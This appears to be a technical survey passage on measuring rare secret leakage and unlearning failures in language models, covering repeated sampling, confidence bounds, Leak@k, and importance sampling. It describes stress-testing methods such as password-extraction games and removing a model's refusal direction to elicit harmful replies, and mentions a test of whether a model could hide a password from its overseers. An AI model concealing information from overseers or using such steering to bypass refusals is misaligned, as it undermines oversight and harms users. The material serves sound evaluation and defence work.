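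These are good reasons to report an average, but the choice of what to average matters. Chatzikokolakis and colleagues propose a compromise that takes the two secrets that are easiest to tell apart and averages over the outputs. On their scale, where 1 is perfect security, the key-revealing assistant scores 0.9999. The older measure that Saeidian and colleagues criticise instead shows a large leak of about 115 bits, because it averages the factor by which the key's probability rises, and that factor is enormous for the one reply that reveals the key.

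An average leak rate shows how often a model fully discloses secrets, as long as it counts only full disclosures. If each disclosure does the same harm, an operator needs only that rate and the number of replies to estimate the expected harm. The average is misleading when it mixes trivial fragments with whole secrets, or when the risk is concentrated on a few prompts that someone can repeat.

### Secrets that leak without being stated

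String matching would have found no leaks in two studies where models revealed a lot of secret information. In one of them, *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, the eight models that refused every direct request also did harmless tasks with a secret number in their context, and the researchers trained decoders to infer the number from the outputs. The decoders recovered 82% of four-digit secrets exactly from Claude Opus 4.6's outputs and 44% from Gemini 3.1 Pro's. For GPT-5.4 nano and Grok 4.1 Fast, they did no better than chance on secrets of four or more digits.

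These figures are for the most revealing tasks and the most successful decoders, and the decoders needed the secret's length. At best, decoders recovered 41% of the individual digits in eight-digit secrets, compared with 10% by chance.

The researchers attribute the leakage to models avoiding the value they are protecting, which reveals information about it. Models that avoided the value more also leaked more. With Claude Opus 4.6, the share of digits recovered rose from 5% under a one-line confidentiality instruction to 64% under a long policy. An instruction that makes full disclosure rarer might therefore increase indirect leakage.

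A judge that reads the text is not much help here. In a separate test on personal facts such as health conditions, one judge inferred 8.2% of the facts that were true of the user and 2.4% of those that were not. A decoder trained on the specific model found 14.0% of the true facts at the same false-positive rate.

*Can You Keep a Secret?* found indirect leakage that could be detected without a trained decoder. Seven language models wrote stories that never contained the secret word, but readers given up to 20 guesses still named it in 45 of 210 trials (21%). The reader in each trial was the same model that had written the story, so the figure may not hold for people. Success ranged from 14 of 30 trials for Claude Opus 4.6 to none for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

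When the instructions told the writers to avoid anything associated with the hidden word, readers named it in only 2 of 210 trials. But when readers were given the word and two stories and asked which story was hiding it, they now chose wrongly far more than half the time for most models. The stories hiding the word stayed so conspicuously far from the word's subject that reversing the reader's answer would often have been right. Short jokes revealed nothing, largely because several models told the same few jokes whatever the word was.

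In a rare full disclosure, one recipient gets the whole secret and needs no skill to use it. Indirect leakage can be present in most outputs, but extracting the secret takes work. A million replies without a canary match are good evidence about full disclosure but no evidence about indirect leakage. That limitation may be tolerable for a long random password, since neither study came close to recovering one. For a four-digit PIN, a diagnosis or any fact with a yes-or-no answer, a tester also needs to measure how well someone could guess the secret from replies that don't state it.

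## Measuring the leak rate by repeated sampling

Once a tester has planted a canary and decided what counts as a disclosure, they measure the leak rate by sending each prompt many times and counting the replies that disclose the secret. The tester needs to report the mean leak rate, the any-of-k rate, the leak rate of the worst prompt and an upper confidence bound, because any one of these can look reassuring when the others don't.

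### Running the test

The tester should first fix the model version, instructions, tools, temperature, top-p and maximum reply length at the values used in the deployment. A low top-p would hide leaks that a deployment with a top-p of 1 would produce, and a reply cut off after 50 tokens can't disclose a password that would have appeared at token 60. Each reply should come from a fresh conversation, with no memory or stored answer carried over, because the formulas below treat replies to a prompt as independent draws.

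Suppose a tester sends 1,000 prompts 300 times each and finds 63 full disclosures in the 300,000 replies. One prompt accounts for 60 of them, another for three, and the remaining 998 for none. The report would look like this:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Mean leak rate | 0.021% |
| Any-of-10 leak rate | 0.099% |
| Worst prompt | 20% |
| 95% upper bound on the mean for new prompts | 0.63% |

The *any-of-k leak rate* is the share of test cases in which at least one of k repeated runs discloses the secret. A tester could measure it by running each prompt exactly k times, but a larger sample gives a more precise estimate. If c of a prompt's n replies leaked, the share of all possible groups of k replies that contain a leak is

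1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With k = 10, this gives 89.7% for the prompt with 60 leaks, 9.7% for the prompt with three and zero for the rest, which averages 0.099% over the 1,000 prompts. Had every prompt been equally risky, the same 63 leaks would have implied an any-of-10 rate of about 0.21%. The rate depends heavily on k, so k should match the number of attempts that a real user could make.

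The worst prompt's 20% leak rate needs checking, because picking the highest of 1,000 results exaggerates it. If all 1,000 prompts had a leak probability of 0.1% per reply, the one with the most leaks would probably have three in 300 replies, an apparent rate of 1%. Sampling the few worst prompts again and reporting the rate in the fresh replies alone corrects this.

The upper bound is 30 times the mean because one prompt produced nearly all the leaks, and another 1,000 prompts might include several like it.

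### The rule of three

Many tests find no leaks at all, but that doesn't show that the leak rate is zero. As before, N independent replies with leak probability p are all clean with probability (1 − p)^N. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this 5%, since any higher leak probability would have produced a clean test less than 5% of the time. Taking logarithms of (1 − p)^N = 0.05 gives

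N × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so the 95% bound is about 3/N, which is known as the *rule of three*. A thousand clean replies give a bound of 0.3%, or 3,000 disclosures per million replies. Lowering the bound to 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 clean replies. For 99% confidence, the bound is about 4.6/N.

The 95% describes how often the method gives a correct bound, not the chance that this particular model's leak rate is below it. If a developer tests 20 versions of a model, all with leak rates exactly at the bound, about one should pass by luck.

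Requiring a perfectly clean test also makes life hard for good models. A model has a 95% chance of producing 300,000 clean replies only if its leak rate is about 1 in 5.8 million, which is 58 times lower than the rate the test sets out to rule out. A larger test that tolerates a few leaks is fairer. The *Clopper–Pearson bound* extends the rule of three to tests with leaks, and gives these requirements for a 95% bound of 1 in 100,000:

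| Leaks allowed | Replies needed | Leak rate at which a model passes 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300,000 | 1 in 5.8 million |
| 1 | 474,000 | 1 in 1.3 million |
| 3 | 775,000 | 1 in 570,000 |
| 10 | 1,700,000 | 1 in 275,000 |

The tester has to choose a row before starting. If they plan for no leaks, see one and keep sampling until the bound looks acceptable, the bound no longer holds with 95% confidence.

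### The password game

A test by Schwarzer and Niekum shows how much can be inferred from finding zero leaks in a sample. In their *password game*, the user tries to extract a one-token password from the system prompt. A single run of the model gives the exact probability that a reply will open with that token. To catch disclosures later in the reply, they also sampled whole replies from Qwen3-4B, an open model with four billion parameters. For this sampling, they used a stricter system prompt that banned indirect disclosure, prescribed a fixed refusal and gave three examples of refusing.

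The experiment compared Qwen3-4B before any training on the game with two trained versions. Each trained version had three training runs with different random seeds, and each run held out seven passwords for testing. For each password, the test used the 32 prompts that were riskiest for the untrained model and 64 others chosen at random. Each version generated four replies of up to 64 tokens to each prompt at temperature 1, for a total of 3 × 7 × 96 × 4 = 8,064 replies.

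The untrained model leaked the password in 388 replies (4.8%). In 218 of them the password was the first token, and in the other 170 it came later, so counting only first tokens would have missed 44% of the leaks. For nearly every password, the riskiest prompt made the model leak it almost every time, far above the 4.8% average. Neither trained version leaked the password in any of its 8,064 replies.

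By the rule of three, finding no leaks in 8,064 replies puts an upper bound of about 3.7 in 10,000 on the leak rate. A model at that bound would disclose the password about 370 times in a million replies. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 100,000 would take about 37 times as many replies.

The bound of 3.7 in 10,000 applies only to the average leak rate across the tested prompts, passwords and three training runs. It holds even if some prompts are riskier than others, because unequal risks make a test with no leaks less likely for the same average. For example, if two prompts each leak a quarter of the time, sampling each once gives no leaks 56% of the time. If one leaks half the time and the other never does, the average is the same, but the chance of no leaks is 50%. A developer would deploy only one of the three trained models, though, and each produced just 2,688 replies, so the bound for a single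 model is 1.1 in 1,000.

A third of the prompts were chosen because they were the riskiest for the untrained model, so its 4.8% leak rate overstates how often it would leak on a random prompt from the collection. Those prompts may not be the riskiest for a trained model. The 5,376 replies to randomly chosen prompts give an upper bound of 5.6 in 10,000 on the trained model's leak rate.

### Why clustered replies weaken the bound

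Most testers want to know about prompts they haven't tried, and four replies to one prompt give them less information about those than one reply to each of four prompts. In the extreme case, where every prompt either always leaks or never does, replies after the first add no information. The password test then contains at most 2,016 independent observations, and the bound rises from 3.7 to about 15 in 10,000.

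Leaks can cluster by password in the same way. If a trained model protected some passwords but not others, its test would contain only seven independent observations, one per password. A model that leaked a third of all passwords would still protect all seven about 6% of the time. A tester who sees no leaks can't estimate how strongly they cluster, so a cautious one has to assume the most extreme clustering.

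The same reasoning applies to the invented test of 1,000 prompts. A prompt's chance of leaking at least once in 300 replies is no lower than its chance of leaking in a single reply, so an upper bound on the share of prompts that leak at least once is also an upper bound on the mean leak rate. Two of the 1,000 prompts leaked, which gives the Clopper–Pearson upper bound of 0.63% in the table.

With a fixed budget, a tester has to trade prompts against replies. Here are three ways to divide 300,000 replies, assuming that all of them are clean:

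| Division | Upper bound on the mean for new prompts, extreme clustering | Upper bound for the worst prompt tested |
|---|---|---|
| 300,000 prompts, 1 reply each | 0.001% | 95% |
| 3,000 prompts, 100 replies each | 0.1% | 3% |
| 30 prompts, 10,000 replies each | 9.5% | 0.03% |

Spreading the samples over many prompts is best for estimating the average leak rate in deployment, but it can't show whether anyone who repeats a particular prompt will get the secret. It usually makes sense to start this way and then use a second budget of samples to repeat the prompts that leaked or came close.

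### Average and worst-case reporting in ConfAIde

Reporting an average alongside an any-of-k rate goes back at least to *Can LLMs Keep a Secret?* (2023), which introduced the privacy benchmark ConfAIde. The paper repeated its tests ten times and counted a case as a worst-case failure if any run leaked, on the grounds that even a single failure can do harm.

One of its tests used 20 invented meeting transcripts. Three people discuss a secret about a colleague, such as a surprise birthday party, and make clear that the colleague shouldn't find out. The colleague then joins the meeting. The model had to write a summary for everyone who attended, leaving out the secret but including a piece of news that everyone needed. These are the results for three of the six models, with one column added to show what the any-of-10 rate would be if all the transcripts were equally risky:

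| Model | Mean leak rate | Any-of-10 rate | Any-of-10 rate if equally risky | Summaries that omitted the news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 39% | 80% | 99% | 10% |
| InstructGPT | 9% | 55% | 61% | 64% |
| Llama 2 | 21% | 75% | 91% | 77% |

InstructGPT looks more than four times as safe as GPT-4 by mean leak rate, but the gap is much smaller after ten runs. InstructGPT's leaks were spread fairly evenly over the transcripts, as the closeness of 55% to 61% shows, so repeated runs exposed leaks in many more transcripts. GPT-4's leaks were more concentrated, and four of its 20 transcripts never leaked. Ten runs without a leak are weak evidence that those four are safe, because each could still have a leak probability of up to 26%.

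InstructGPT had a low average leak rate, but it left the news out of 64% of its summaries. If these omissions also count as errors, InstructGPT failed 68% of the time and GPT-4 42%. A leak rate should therefore come with a measure of usefulness. These models are now old, and their leak rates are too high to count as rare disclosure, so the study matters mainly for its method.

### Testing models that are supposed to have forgotten

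Repeated sampling also changed how researchers judge unlearning. In 2024, Scholten and colleagues tested a version of Llama 2 that other researchers had trained to forget the Harry Potter books. They counted an answer as a leak if it contained the relevant keyword. Greedy decoding produced no leaks, but sampling did. For 38% of the questions, the upper bound on the leak probability was above 10%.

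That 38% is the share of questions for which the upper bound on the leak rate exceeded 10%, not the share on which the model leaked more than 10% of the time. The bound is always higher than the measured rate, by an amount that depends on the number of replies. At 95% confidence, 28 replies with no leaks would give a bound above 10%. With 1,024 replies per question, the number in the paper's other tests, it would take about 87 leaks. The qualitative finding doesn't depend on the bound, because a single correct answer shows that greedy decoding missed something.

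The paper proposes four upper bounds. The first is the Clopper–Pearson bound, which applies when each reply either leaks the secret or doesn't, and reduces to the rule of three when none leak. The second applies to graded scores and bounds the probability that a reply reveals more than a chosen share of the secret. The last two bound the mean and the standard deviation of the score. All four hold for any distribution of scores, which is useful because nobody knows a model's distribution in advance.

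For rare full disclosure, the first bound is much tighter than the second. The second takes the observed share of replies above the threshold and adds a margin of √(ln(1/α)/(2n)), where n is the number of replies and α is 0.05 for 95% confidence. This margin is valid for every threshold at once, but it shrinks slowly as n grows. After 1,024 clean replies it is still 3.8%, compared with 0.3% from the rule of three. Lowering the bound to 1 in 100,000 would take about 15 billion clean replies, compared with 300,000 under the rule of three. A tester who only cares about full disclosure should score each reply as yes or no and use the first bound.

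Scholten and colleagues also suggest a quick score for use during development, the mean plus twice the standard deviation. The trickling model would score 0.01, because its severity never varies, and the all-or-nothing model would score 0.21, although both have a mean severity of 0.01. However, a test that finds no leaks scores 0 whether it had ten replies or a million, so the score can't replace a confidence bound.

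### Leak@k

Reisizadeh and colleagues measured how quickly leaks accumulate as someone samples more replies. Their measure, *Leak@k*, is the expected score of the most revealing reply among k. When each reply scores 0 or 1, this is the any-of-k leak rate. They sampled 200 replies to each question and estimated Leak@k for values of k from 1 to 128. For yes-or-no scores they used the formula given earlier, and for graded scores they used an extension of it. Taking the highest score among only k replies would also be right on average, but that estimate would vary more from one test to the next.

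The main results come from TOFU, a set of questions about invented authors, on which they tested a model with one billion parameters. A second model judged whether each reply implied the correct answer. At temperature 1 and top-p 1, the rates were:

| Model | k = 1 | k = 16 | k = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 28.8% | 72.3% | 88.6% |
| Retrained without the authors | 16.9% | 44.7% | 62.2% |
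| Unlearned with NPO | 20.6% | 55.8% | 74.5% |
| Unlearned with BLUR-NPO | 10.9% | 37.3% | 55.2% |
| Unlearned with LoUK | 4.9% | 28.8% | 60.2% |
| Unlearned with RULE, the paper's own method | 0.1% | 1.1% | 4.1% |

LoUK leaked less than half as often as BLUR-NPO in a single reply, but more often over 128 replies. Anyone choosing between the two by their average leak rate would therefore pick the one that leaks more under repeated sampling. This is an exception, since the paper reports that methods mostly keep the same order as the number of replies changes. RULE's rate also grew about fortyfold between one reply and 128, although it stayed far below the others.

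The retrained model in the second row was never trained on data about the invented authors, but it still gave a correct answer at least once in 128 replies for 62.2% of the questions. Some answers are easy to guess, such as the field an author writes about, so a correct answer isn't always a leak. NPO's 74.5% is only about 12 percentage points above this guessing rate, and BLUR-NPO's 55.2% is below it. Tests need a comparison model like this one unless their secrets are practically impossible to guess, as long random canaries are.

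The growth with k also shows that the risk varied between questions. If every question had NPO's average leak probability of 20.6%, 16 replies would have leaked 97.5% of the answers. The measured figure was 55.8%, so some answers leaked often and others hardly ever did.

Leak@k is harder to interpret when replies can get partial credit. On MUSE, the set of news articles, the score was the share of the correct answer's words that appeared in the reply. NPO's score rose from 0.23 for one reply to 0.94 for the best of 128. That could mean it gave 94% of the answers in full or most of every answer.

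Estimates for individual questions are also very noisy when k is close to the number of replies. With 200 replies, no leaks gives an estimated any-of-128 rate of 0%, while one leak gives 64%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2% to 97%. Averaging over many questions reduces the noise, but such an estimate is too noisy to quote for a single prompt. The measure can also miss other failures. On WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge, the NPO model scored zero for leakage in free-form answers because it wrote gibberish.

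### Secret-keeping tests in system cards

Developers publish safety results for new models in documents called *system cards*, but the available scores are much less informative than a leak rate. Wizwand's *Instruction Following Safety on Instruction Hierarchy Phrase and Password Protection*, a third-party table of results, lists password-protection scores for OpenAI's o1, a model from December 2024, of 100% in the user setting and 96% in the developer setting. For protecting a phrase, o1 scored 91% and 70% in the same settings. OpenAI's earlier GPT-4o scored 69% for passwords and 82% for phrases in the developer setting, so o1 was better at protecting passwords there but worse at protecting phrases.

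More recently, OpenAI published password results for GPT-5 Mini in a post about training models to prioritize system or developer instructions over a user's. On a password game called Gandalf, the model scored 0.99 both before and after this training in one setting, and its score rose from 0.98 to 1.00 in another. On TensorTrust, a related game, its score in the second setting rose from 0.76 to 0.91.

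Neither table gives the number of attempts, so a reader can't calculate a confidence bound. A perfect score would put the upper bound on the failure rate at 3% for 100 attempts and 0.3% for 1,000. The scores are also rounded, so a printed 1.00 could mean anything above 0.995, which allows nearly one failure in 200. Beyond about 600 attempts, this rounding adds more uncertainty than sampling does. The failure rate could have fallen from 1.5% to 0.5% without changing the printed 0.99. Scores printed to two decimal places can't show a leak rate of 1 in 100,000.

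Newer system cards don't clearly fill the gap. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April, lists a test called "Hiding a secret password", but in a section on capabilities for evading safeguards. The test presumably checks whether a model could conceal information from its overseers, so a high score would be a warning, not evidence that the model protects a customer's data. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), published in May, divides its robustness results into jailbreaks and prompt injection, with no separate heading for passwords or phrases. Any developer that runs a secret-keeping test could make the result far more useful by reporting the number of prompts, replies per prompt and leaks.

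## Estimating leak probabilities too small to sample

Repeated sampling becomes impractical when leaks are very rare. By the rule of three, ruling out a leak probability of 1 in 100 million on a single prompt takes about 300 million clean replies. A tester with access to more than the model's text may need far fewer replies. They can calculate the secret's probability directly, sample from a version of the model that leaks more often and correct for the difference, or extrapolate from the numbers the model computes internally.

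### Scoring the secret itself

A tester can append the secret to a prompt, as if the model had already written it, and read off the probability of each of the secret's tokens. Multiplying these gives the exact probability that a reply will begin with the secret. For the eight-token password described earlier, one run of the model gives 0.0007. Estimating that probability by sampling, with a standard error of 10%, would take about 140,000 replies. One run would be enough even if the probability were one in a trillion.

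The tester has to apply the deployment's temperature and top-p to the token probabilities before multiplying them. With a top-p of 0.99, the correct estimate in this example would be zero.

The product covers only replies that open with the secret in exactly that form. It leaves out encoded versions, a "yes" to a correct guess, and leaks later in the reply. In Schwarzer and Niekum's password game, 44% of the untrained model's leaks came later in the reply. The product is therefore a lower bound on the leak probability, and a low value doesn't show that the model is safe.

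A tester can raise the lower bound by adding up the probabilities of several likely replies that contain the secret, as long as no reply is the beginning of another. They can also sample replies and compute the secret's probability at every position, which shows where the model comes close to stating it. But sampling misses leaks that follow a rare opening. If a model writes "Sure, it's" in one reply in 100,000 and then nearly always gives the password, a sample of 1,000 replies will almost certainly not contain that opening.

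### How many attempts an extraction takes

Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, used this calculation to measure how much of their training text models can reproduce. They gave a model the first 50 tokens of a training example and calculated the probability, p_z, that it would continue with exactly the next 50. By their definition, an example is *(n, p)-discoverably extractable* if n independent replies have at least a probability p of including the correct continuation. This requires

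1 − (1 − p_z)^n ≥ p, or n ≥ log(1 − p) / log(1 − p_z).

If p_z is 0.001, a 90% chance of extraction takes 2,302 queries, a 50% chance takes 693, and a 10% chance takes 106. The 10% threshold matters more for a secret, since few operators would accept even that much risk. Hayes and colleagues suggest limiting each user to fewer than n queries, which works only if users can't pool their attempts.

To check the formula, they generated 1,000 continuations for each of 250 Wikipedia passages, and the results matched the calculated probabilities.

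One of their examples has the same pattern as the eight-token password. With greedy decoding, a model reproduced the first 36 tokens of a 50-token passage correctly. The next correct token was only the second most probable, so the model produced a different one and never returned to the passage. Each remaining token of the passage was the most probable one given the correct tokens before it. With sampling, the model reproduced the entire passage 16.2% of the time.

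The main experiments used 10,000 publicly available emails from the energy company Enron. With greedy decoding, the model Pythia 2.8B reproduced 1.3% of the continuations. With sampling and unlimited attempts, the figure rose to 9.04%. It could not rise further because the sampling drew only from the 40 most probable tokens at each step, so it could never produce text that needed a less probable one. For the larger Pythia 12B, the figures were 3.07% and 16.07%.

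Greedy decoding can also rank models wrongly. It made Pythia 1B look more prone to reproducing the emails than GPT-Neo 1.3B, but GPT-Neo had the higher extraction rate at the same p for every number of attempts.

With enough attempts, a model might produce the right text by chance. Hayes and colleagues tested this on emails that Pythia 2.8B had not seen in training. After 500,000 queries, 0.3% of the unseen emails had at least a 90% chance of being extracted, compared with 4.4% of the training emails.

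These rates don't apply to protected secrets, because the models were continuing text and had no instruction to withhold any of it. The paper's only separate test of personal data was a small one on phone numbers, which models reproduced more often when the numbers appeared more often in the training data.

Later researchers have applied the method to copyrighted books. Luo, Yu and colleagues (2026) report in *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* that this work showed some models had memorised certain books much more fully than people had thought, in some cases almost completely. Luo and colleagues extended the method to *diffusion language models*, which start with blanks and fill them in over several steps instead of writing from left to right. The probability of a secret then depends on the order in which the model fills the blanks. Because that order can change from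 run to run, they average the probability over several runs. They report that diffusion models reproduced much less memorised personal information than ordinary models given the same opening text. They also found that filling in fewer blanks at a time made exact reproduction more likely, so a setting that seems to affect only speed can also change the leak rate.

### Sampling from a model that leaks more often

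*Importance sampling* can include leaks that a tester didn't think to write down. The tester draws replies from a *proposal*, a version of the model that discloses the secret much more often, and gives each reply a weight to correct for the change. If P(y) is the probability of reply y under the real model and Q(y) is its probability under the proposal, the weight is w(y) = P(y)/Q(y). The estimated leak probability from k replies is

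(1/k) × the sum of w(y) over the replies that disclose the secret.

If the proposal writes a leaking reply 10,000 times as often as the real model does, that reply counts as one ten-thousandth of a disclosure. The estimate is correct on average, provided that the proposal can produce every leak the real model can. If the real model sometimes discloses a password in French but the proposal never writes French, the estimate leaves out those leaks, however many replies the tester draws.

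Suppose the true leak probability is 0.00001 and the proposal leaks 10% of the time. If all leaking replies have the same weight, it is 0.0001. A thousand draws would contain about 100 leaks, and the standard error would be about 10% of the estimate. Ordinary sampling would need roughly 11 million replies to be as precise.

In practice, the weights are uneven and the gain is much smaller. Suppose the real model leaks in two equally common ways, by complying and by quoting the secret in a refusal. The proposal complies readily, so 9.9% of its replies leak by complying and 0.1% leak in a refusal. Each leaking refusal must count about 100 times as much as each compliant leak. A sample of 1,000 replies has a 37% chance of containing no leaking refusals, in which case the tester would report about half the true rate, with an apparent error of 10% and no sign that anything was missing. Getting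 the true error down to 10% would take about 28,000 replies instead of 1,000.

Long replies make the problem worse because the weight is the product of the ratios of the two models' probabilities at every token. If the ratio typically varies by 10% at each token, independently of the others, the weights of 200-token replies typically vary by a factor of about four in either direction. At 20% per token, the factor is about 17. For a canary, the tester can reduce this variation by calculating the weight only up to the end of the secret, since later text can't undo the disclosure.

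### Importance sampling in real models

Angell and colleagues found a way to build proposals for models that refuse harmful requests. They averaged a model's *activations*, the numbers it computes internally as it reads text, over 128 harmful requests and over 128 harmless ones. The difference between the two averages gives a direction associated with refusing. Partly removing that direction from the activations, a technique called *activation steering*, makes the model refuse less often.

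Stronger steering produces more harmful replies but also makes the weights more uneven. Angell and colleagues therefore also blended the steered model's token probabilities with the original model's, and used the steered model only for the first part of a reply, then switched to the original. After the switch, every token has the same probability under the proposal and the original model, so the weight stops changing. They chose the steering strength, the blend and the switching point with an automatic search on 10% of the requests, and used the same settings for every request.

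The paper tests the method on the same 313 harmful requests and five models as its repeated-sampling experiment. It draws 1,000 replies per request from the proposal and compares the estimates with those from 10,000 ordinary replies. Most estimates agreed, and the paper reports that importance sampling needed 10 to 20 times fewer replies overall. The method could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 replies. On 20 questions meant to elicit flattery and 20 meant to elicit invented facts, it was at least as accurate as ordinary sampling at every sample size. The gain was larger for flattery, which was rarer.

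The gain is much smaller than the 11,000-fold gain in the toy example, partly because the weights were uneven and partly because many of the harmful replies were not very rare to begin with. The comparison also provides little evidence about the rarest replies. An event with a probability of 1 in 10,000 is expected only once in 10,000 ordinary replies, and Angell and colleagues left out requests for which ordinary sampling found no harmful replies. Some of their estimates are as low as 5 in a trillion, which is too low to check by sampling.

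Mistakes by the judge can also inflate the estimate. If the judge wrongly flags an ordinary refusal that both models write equally often, that refusal has a weight of 1. In a sample of 1,000, it adds 0.001 to the estimate, which is 100 times the true leak probability in the toy example. Checking for an exact match to a canary instead avoids this problem.

Angell and colleagues also used the method to study changes in wording, having another model rewrite each request 25 times without trying to make it more effective. For one request about spreading xenophobia, the estimated chance of a harmful reply from Llama-3.1-8B rose from about 1 in 8 million to 28% for the most harmful rewording. Ordinary sampling confirmed that the rewordings with the highest estimates produced harmful replies quickly. If secrets behave similarly, a tiny leak probability for one prompt is weak evidence about a paraphrase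 of it.

Applying the method to secrets would require a proposal that discloses a canary more often. Removing the refusal direction might be a poor choice, because it would make refusals that quote the secret rarer, and these made up 27 of 52 leaks in Lee and Lee's experiment. Blending in the original model would help keep such refusals in the sample but make sampling less efficient.

### The claim of 30 times fewer replies

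Pernice and Aranguri proposed an alternative to importance sampling in a May 2026 post, *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*. (A rollout is a sampled reply.) They took Qwen 3 4B and a copy with the refusal direction removed, and at each token they blended the two models' *logits*, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities. A setting α controls the blend, from 0 (only the altered model) to 1 (only the original).

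Their method first finds a blend that complies with a harmful request at least half the time. It then moves back towards the original model in steps of 0.05, measuring the compliance rate at each step until a sample contains no compliant replies. The logarithm of the rate fell almost linearly as α rose, so they fitted a line to the measured rates and extended it to α = 1.

Extrapolation can considerably magnify small errors in the measured rates. Suppose a blend complies 30% of the time at α = 0.4 and 1% of the time at α = 0.7. A line through these two points predicts a rate of 0.033% for the original model. If the sample of 100 replies at α = 0.7 contained two compliant replies instead of one, the prediction would be 0.13%, four times higher. Fitting more points reduces this noise but doesn't help if the true relationship is curved. The method may also tend to overestimate. A blend that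 complies 0.2% of the time enters the fit only if its 100 replies include a compliant one, and then its measured rate is at least 1%.

The test used harmful requests that Qwen 3 4B had refused 100 times out of 100. Pernice and Aranguri divided these into requests that it answered at least once in 100,000 replies and requests that it never answered. They then measured how well each method ranked the first group above the second. Their method matched ordinary sampling that used up to 30 times as many replies, and it outperformed importance sampling.

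This is much weaker evidence about the probabilities themselves than about their ranking, because the ranking would be the same if every estimate were 100 times too high. A tester who has to decide whether a model leaks once in a million replies or once in 10,000 needs the actual probability.

The post's comparison with importance sampling is also limited evidence against Angell and colleagues' method. Pernice and Aranguri drew their importance samples from the fully altered model, with no blending, switching or search for the best steering strength, although Angell and colleagues had found that these choices strongly affect the error. The post therefore shows only that extrapolation beat an untuned version of importance sampling on one small model. The figures of 30 and 10 to 20 don't show which method is more efficient, because they come from different models, requests and measures of accuracy.

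A fair comparison would run both methods on the same prompts with the same number of replies and measure how far each estimate is from the truth. The blended models in the post might make good proposals, since the method already computes both models' scores for every token. Until someone runs that test, importance sampling has the advantage that more replies bring its estimate closer to the truth, provided the proposal can generate every possible leak, whereas more replies can't correct an extrapolation that assumes the wrong curve.

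### Extrapolating from internal activations

Importance sampling has to find examples of the rare event, which may be impossible if only a very unusual prompt triggers it. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) looked for a method that doesn't need such examples. They give the example of a model that outputs a cryptographic hash, a random-looking string computed from its input. Finding an input that produces a particular hash is practically impossible, but the probability of that hash is easy to estimate by treating the output as random.

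The study used very small models with one, two or four layers. The prompts were strings of tokens drawn at random, and each model chose its next token greedily, so all the randomness came from the prompt. The task was to estimate how often a model would output a particular token. The tokens chosen had true probabilities between 1 in a billion and 1 in 100,000, measured by running each model on about 4.3 billion prompts. Each estimation method could use only 65,536 runs.

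Their main *activation extrapolation* method records the model's activations just before it scores the possible next tokens. It splits each set of activations into a part along a direction that favours the target token and a remainder. It then pairs the first part from every prompt with the remainder from every other prompt, and counts how many combinations would produce the target.

Suppose an output requires two unusual features, one in each part, and each occurs in one prompt in 1,000. If they are independent, they occur together once in a million prompts, so a sample of 65,536 would probably contain no examples of both, though each feature would appear about 66 times. Pairing every first part with every second part gives about 4.3 billion combinations, of which about 4,300 have both features. This is the correct rate of one in a million. But if the two features never occur together in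 real prompts, the method still gives one in a million when the true probability is zero.

Wu and Hilton found that importance sampling was more accurate than activation extrapolation, and that both beat ordinary sampling. They used importance sampling to search for unusual prompts, whereas Angell and colleagues kept the prompt fixed and looked for unusual replies. Before scoring the methods, Wu and Hilton adjusted the estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, because many estimates were exactly zero and their measure of error couldn't handle zeros. A real tester couldn't fit this formula, because they wouldn't know the true probabilities.

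Parulekar and Liu's *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (July 2026) repeated the comparison without that adjustment. It also corrected a mistake in the activation extrapolation code, which improved that method's results. Importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens because it never found a prompt that produced them. Activation extrapolation avoided this but tended to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens. Its two parts are uncorrelated by construction, but they can still depend on each other in ways that matter at the extremes.

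Parulekar and Liu proposed another method, a form of *multilevel splitting*. It starts with 2,000 artificial sets of activations, discards those furthest from producing the target token, and replaces them with altered copies of the rest. After several rounds, the surviving sets produce the target. The estimate is the product of the shares that survived each round, so if a tenth survived each of five rounds, the estimate would be 1 in 100,000.

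Which method looks best depends on how much worse it is to underestimate a risk than to overestimate it. These are the average errors for the four-layer model, where lower is better and only figures in the same column are comparable:

| Method | Both errors penalised about equally | Underestimates penalised more |
|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling over prompts (better of two versions) | 380 | 279,000 |
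| Activation extrapolation | 47 | 857 |
| Multilevel splitting | 28 | 4,547 |

Splitting was less biased overall but occasionally gave estimates that were far too low. Activation extrapolation did better in the second column because its errors were mostly overestimates. Overestimating the leak probability is usually the safer mistake when deciding whether to trust a model with secrets, although a large overestimate could rule out a good model.

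Splitting also depends heavily on the assumed distribution of activations. In a check on 12 difficult tokens, one estimate was at least 1,000 times too low under the paper's usual assumption. When Parulekar and Liu instead assumed a normal distribution, which makes extreme values much rarer, 11 of the 12 estimates were at least 1,000 times too low. In a real test, the true probabilities would be unknown, so the tester couldn't check the estimates against them.

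Neither paper shows that these methods work on a deployed assistant. A password usually has several tokens, and users don't write random strings. Parulekar and Liu acknowledge that nobody has tested whether their results hold for modern large models.

### What a tester needs

| Method | Access needed | Tested on |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring the secret | Probabilities of tokens the tester chooses | Memorised text, some phone numbers and one-token passwords |
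| Importance sampling over replies | Weights to steer the model, and token probabilities from both versions | Harmful requests, flattery and invented facts |
| Extrapolating between blended models | Token scores from the original and a less safe version | Harmful requests |
| Activation extrapolation and splitting | Internal activations and the weights that turn them into token scores | Single tokens in very small models |

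In these experiments, only the first method has been tried on anything like a secret, and it gives only a lower bound. A developer can use all four methods on its own model, and anyone can use them on a model with public weights. An outside tester who receives only text can't use any of them.

Importance sampling may sometimes work with only token probabilities, without access to the model's weights. If the secret is in the system prompt, a tester could use the same model without the instruction to protect the secret as the proposal, then score its replies under the real instructions. Angell and colleagues mention prompting as a way to build a proposal, but their experiments used steering. Before relying on this approach for a rare leak, a tester would need to check it on a canary that leaks often enough to measure by ordinary sampling.

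## Forecasting the worst prompts of deployment from a small test

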